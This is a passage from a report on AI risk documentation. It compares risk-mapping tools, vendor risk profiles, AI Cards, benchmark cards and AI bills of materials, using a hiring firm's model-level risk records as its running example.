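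### From a described use to risks and controls

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through IBM's online demonstration. The user describes a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice based on their medical history. The user then picks a list of risks and a language model to do the risk assessment.

The language model compares the description with the list and returns the risks it identifies as likely, including data privacy and confabulation. When the user selects confabulation, the program shows its definition, related risks from other lists, controls, and benchmarks that test for it. The user can download the results and pass them to developers.

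The user never enters the name of the model that will run the medical chatbot. The language model the user picks only does the assessment. Two hospitals that entered the same description would therefore get much the same suggestions, even if one hospital's model made up answers twice as often as the other's.

*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM prototype that drafts answers to a compliance questionnaire from the user's description. The user can correct the answers, and a language model uses them to identify risks and rate each one high, medium or low. The prototype then searches the organisation's inventory for models with test results on the most important risks, and recommends the model with the lowest total risk. If results are missing, it proposes more tests. It also suggests controls, and a risk stays open until someone has put a control in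 place and documented it.

Only some of the links in these programs concern a named model.

| Link | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From a use to a risk | Any system with that use | Medical advice and made-up answers |
| From a risk to a benchmark | Any model the benchmark can test | Bias and a set of questions about social groups |
| From a risk to a control | Any system with that risk | Toxic output and a filter |
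| From a model to a test result | A named model | A model's score on a bias test |
| From a model to facts about how its developer built it | A named model | Its licence and training data |

The test results come closest here to a model-level risk record, but the prototype reduces each score to 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the model did better than, about as well as, or worse than a set of reference models. These marks are relative, like the scores in the AI Risk Database, so even a 1 doesn't show that a model is fit for hiring.

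Facts about how the developer built a model get similar marks: 1 if known and acceptable, −1 if known and unacceptable, and 0 if unknown. An organisation sets its own policy on what is acceptable, and it should also decide whether to accept unknowns.

### How accurate are the suggestions?

Neither IBM team measured how often the suggested risks were right. Daly and colleagues tested two other steps, the questionnaire and the extraction of facts from documents.

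The language model was tested on the questionnaire using 42 invented descriptions of planned uses. Given worked examples, it answered 81% of yes-or-no questions and 73% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The multiple-choice figure rose to about 92% when users could pick from a few suggested answers. One question is whether the input includes personal information. If the hiring firm accepted a wrong "no", the program might never suggest a privacy risk.

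To test the extraction, the researchers listed the facts on one IBM model's card by hand and compared the list with the output of several automated methods. The best general method found 88% of the listed facts, and 77% of what it extracted matched the list. Some of the remaining 23% was true but irrelevant. One card is too few to show how well the method works on others, particularly those from developers who write less clearly than IBM. The prototype links each fact to its source, so a person can check the doubtful ones.

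The evidence on the finished tools is informal. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the demonstration and positive comments from users. *Risk Atlas Nexus*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, lists no examples of use, but this proves little because users have to submit them.

A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Experts could list the risks of 50 described uses without seeing the program's answers. Researchers could then count how many of those risks the program missed and how many of its suggestions the experts rejected. They could also repeat each request with a different language model as the assessor, since a firm would want to know if its list of risks depended on that choice.

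### Do vendors supply records for named products?

Credo AI, which sells governance software, has published records for named products. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2024) propose a standard report that buyers could read before deploying a system. They wrote examples for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT services, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney.

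A profile sorts risks into nine categories, such as fairness and bias, privacy, security, and abuse and misuse. For each category, it shows whether the risk applies and whether the developer has done anything about it. It also covers published test results and checks the product against eight laws and standards, including the GDPR.

A buyer can't tell from a mitigation tick how much a measure reduces a risk. Sherman and Eisenberg give a tick for any measure that makes a risk less likely or less severe than it would be with a model trained only to perform well. A filter that blocks 5% of harmful requests would get the same tick as one that blocks 95%. Sherman and Eisenberg also warn that counting ticks gives every risk equal weight. In their example, which is close to the hiring firm's problem, a remote risk that a model learns to acquire resources would count as much as the immediate risk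 that it brings racial stereotypes into employment decisions.

Sherman and Eisenberg worked from public information, without the developers' help, so they could include facts that a developer would rather omit, but they had no access to unpublished tests. The profiles also describe products, and a product such as Claude has had many versions since 2024, so a buyer would need to find out which version a profile covers before relying on it.

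IBM makes broader claims about its own work. According to Bagehorn and colleagues, many business customers have used the Risk Atlas to think about the risks of their AI. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report "strong customer interest" after trying the tools with one of IBM's main products. Neither claim comes with figures on whether customers found more risks or prevented any harm. Before paying for a platform, the hiring firm could ask the vendor to show its record for one exact model version, with the date and source of the evidence.

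### AI Cards

Developed by the European Commission's research centre and two Dublin universities, *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format that starts from the system's use. Each card is a one-page summary with nine sections, including intended use, data, human involvement, risks and planned changes. The intended use has the same five parts that ExploreGen adopted, such as the purpose and the people affected. Each card also has a version that software can read and search.

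Their example is Proctify, an invented system that watches students through a webcam during online exams. Its provider has found that it is less accurate for students with darker skin and raises more false alarms for those who wear glasses. The visual card shows only how likely and severe the risks are for broad areas such as fundamental rights, while the machine-readable version can hold the details.

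An AI Card gives the name and version of each component and links to the component's own documentation, rather than describing the model itself. The hiring firm could therefore make one card for its chatbot and one for its spelling tool, both linked to the same record for the model. If a tester found a new weakness in the model, the firm would only need to update that record, though someone would still have to work out what the weakness meant for each system. Compliance Cards divide the information in a similar way, but are designed to let a program apply legal rules.

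Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 students studying data protection and AI law, some of whom already held senior jobs. The format scored 66 out of 100 for usability. On average, the students leaned towards thinking people would need technical help to use it, and some suggested adding the system's limitations and test dates. The survey measured their opinions of the format, not whether they could use it to spot a risky system.

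| | What it describes | Where the model's dialect weakness would go | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Atlas Nexus | A planned use, linked to risks, tests and controls | A test result attached to the model | Informal feedback |
| AI Risk Profile | A named product | The category for fairness and bias | Five examples by its designers |
| AI Card | One intended use of a system | The model's own documentation, through a link | A survey of 23 students |

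### What a usable risk record contains

A risk record should give outside readers enough detail to decide whether a problem applies to their own system and, if it might, to repeat the test. The table shows an example record for a fictional model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Example-7B-Instruct 1.2, the 16-bit file, with a code calculated from the file |
| Parent model | Example-7B-Base 1.0 |
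| Risk | Underrates English letters by second-language writers |
| Conditions | The model scores letters from 0 to 100, with neutral instructions and no extra documents |
| Evidence | In 300 pairs of letters with the same content, the second-language letter scored 6 points lower on average |
| Date of the test | 14 September 2026 |
| Source | A university team with no ties to the provider; the letters and code are public |
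| Affected uses | Scoring or ranking people by their writing, but not extracting dates from CVs |
| Mitigation | An instruction to ignore style reduced the gap to 3 points in the same test |
| Tested, no problem found | Typing errors (a gap of less than 1 point) |
| Not tested | Dialects, other languages, compressed versions |
| Next review | When version 1.3 comes out, or by September 2027 |

With this record, the hiring firm could calculate the code for its own file to confirm that it has the tested version, copy the instruction about style, and run the same 300 pairs through its chatbot. The record also shows that nobody has tested dialects, so the firm would know to run that test itself.

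Even with all these fields, a reader who doesn't know what a test measures could misunderstand the evidence. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard description for benchmarks, with fields for the data source, how to calculate and interpret the score, known limitations and unsuitable uses. According to its card, BBQ, a popular bias test with 58,492 questions, covers only certain kinds of social bias and US English. A firm that read the card would know that a good BBQ score is weak evidence of how a model handles cover letters from second-language writers.

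Each card also names the risks in IBM's Risk Atlas that the benchmark tests for, so a program can find a suitable test for a given risk. Sokol and colleagues matched more than 130 benchmarks to existing lists of risks and found many for bias but few for other risks, such as the effect on jobs. If a risk has no suitable test, the platform should label it "no test available".

### What happens when the model changes?

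A new version, fine-tuning or compression can change a model's behaviour, so the platform can't simply copy old records to the new model. It should still keep them, because old weaknesses can suggest what to test first. The next table shows how the hiring firm's platform could treat five changes.

| Change | Records that still apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The firm moves the same file to another server | All of them | Nothing, if the file's code still matches |
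| The firm rewrites the chatbot's instructions | All records about the model | The chatbot's scores for each group of applicants |
| The firm switches to a 3-bit version | Basic limits, such as the maximum length of text | Bias, accuracy and refusals |
| The firm fine-tunes the model on old application letters | Basic limits, and probably missing languages | Bias, refusals and leaks of personal data |
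| The provider releases a new version | None, until someone checks | Every weakness that matters for the firm's uses |

The firm can save a lot of time by retesting only the weaknesses that could affect its tools. If the model had 25 recorded weaknesses and each took two hours to retest, retesting all of them would take 50 hours. If only five could affect the chatbot or the spelling tool, retesting those would take 10 hours.

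The people responsible also need to find out when a record or a model changes. Suppose a tester publishes the invented record above. The platform would look up the model in the firm's inventory and find the chatbot, the spelling tool and perhaps a program that extracts dates from CVs. Because the record lists the affected uses, the platform could alert only the chatbot's manager. A vendor that has built the same model into a screening tool should also get the alert and pass it on to its customers, such as the city council, which might have to update its impact assessment.

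Owners of derived models should get the alert with a note that nobody has tested their version. The platform can send it only if someone has recorded which model each version was derived from. If the firm uses a model over the internet, the alert depends on the provider announcing the change.

The law gives only partial guidance on when to update documents. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system is an obvious trigger, but Golpayegani and colleagues point out that it isn't clear which changes count as substantial. The hiring firm could avoid this ambiguity by setting its own simpler rule, such as repeating its main tests whenever the model file, the instructions or the documents change.

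### Bills of materials for AI

The city council can't look up its chatbot's model if the vendor doesn't disclose it. Software buyers have a similar problem with hidden components. One solution is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, buyers can search these lists to see which of their products contain it. A bill of materials for AI would also list models and datasets. The council could find the model's name there and then search a risk catalogue for that model's known weaknesses.

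In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, published a list of what such a document should include. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends about 50 fields in seven groups. For each model, these include:

- its name, version, producer and date;
- at least one identifier that software can read;
- a hash, which is a code calculated from the model's file;
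- a description with known limitations and the model it came from.

Another field links to databases of known vulnerabilities. The guidance is about cybersecurity, so its performance measures cover things like resistance to attack and uptime, but not fairness. A vendor could mention the dialect weakness under "known limitations", but as free text, which would be hard to compare across models automatically.

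The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that it can serve as a minimum standard, because nothing in it is mandatory and fields such as "security controls" are so open-ended. The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets, but Friedman and Leiserson argue that there is still no agreement on which fields everyone should fill in. They want industry, government and researchers to agree on a short list first, and buyers to ask for it in contracts. The council could ask for those fields in the contract for its chatbot.

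Current AI bills of materials are often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free OWASP program to generate them for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average file scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. The lowest score was 47, partly because every file had the basic fields, such as the format and serial number, that are worth 20 points.

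The files were emptiest in the parts that matter most for risk. On average, they contained only about 20% of the model card information the program looks for, which includes limitations, safety risks and ethical considerations. Every file gave the model's name, version and an identifier, 73% gave a licence, and only 39% named a dataset. A bill of materials can already help a firm work out which model it has, but the program can't add warnings the developer never wrote.

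### Why is it hard to exchange records?

Organisations sort risks in different ways. The 74 frameworks in the MIT repository overlap but don't match, and Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues note that most such lists have been published only as text in papers, which software can't easily use. They have added their vocabulary to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a larger shared resource that also covers data protection law, but have so far found only two studies that use it that way. A simpler step would be to keep the tester's original wording alongside any category in every record, so that readers can see what was lost in translating between lists.

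Models also lack a single agreed identifier. The G7 guidance recommends listing all that exist, including package addresses, which point to where a file is published, and commit hashes, which mark one saved version of it. Names are unreliable because developers reuse and change them. A file hash identifies one exact file, so it changes if a developer saves the same parameters in another format, even though the model should behave almost identically. A model that is available only over the internet has no public file, so outsiders can't calculate its hash. The safest record gives the name, version, hash and parent model, and marks whatever is unknown.

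Suppliers may not want to share detailed records of weaknesses, since a rejected applicant could use one to help prove that the supplier knew about the problem. Sherman and Eisenberg found that many developers are reluctant to disclose how they designed and trained their systems, citing competitors or the risk of misuse. Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues note that the documentation for one high-risk system may depend on confidential information from several companies, which raises questions of trust and liability that they leave open. Public records will therefore probably come mostly from independent testers, and a firm that wants the supplier's own results may have to agree to keep them confidential.

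Records also become outdated. A provider may change an online service within weeks of a test, and relative scores can stop being accurate even if the model never changes. A model that Daly and colleagues' program rated above average in 2024 could be well below average now because competing models have improved. A platform that stored only the rating would keep recommending the model, so it should also store the original score and the list of reference models.
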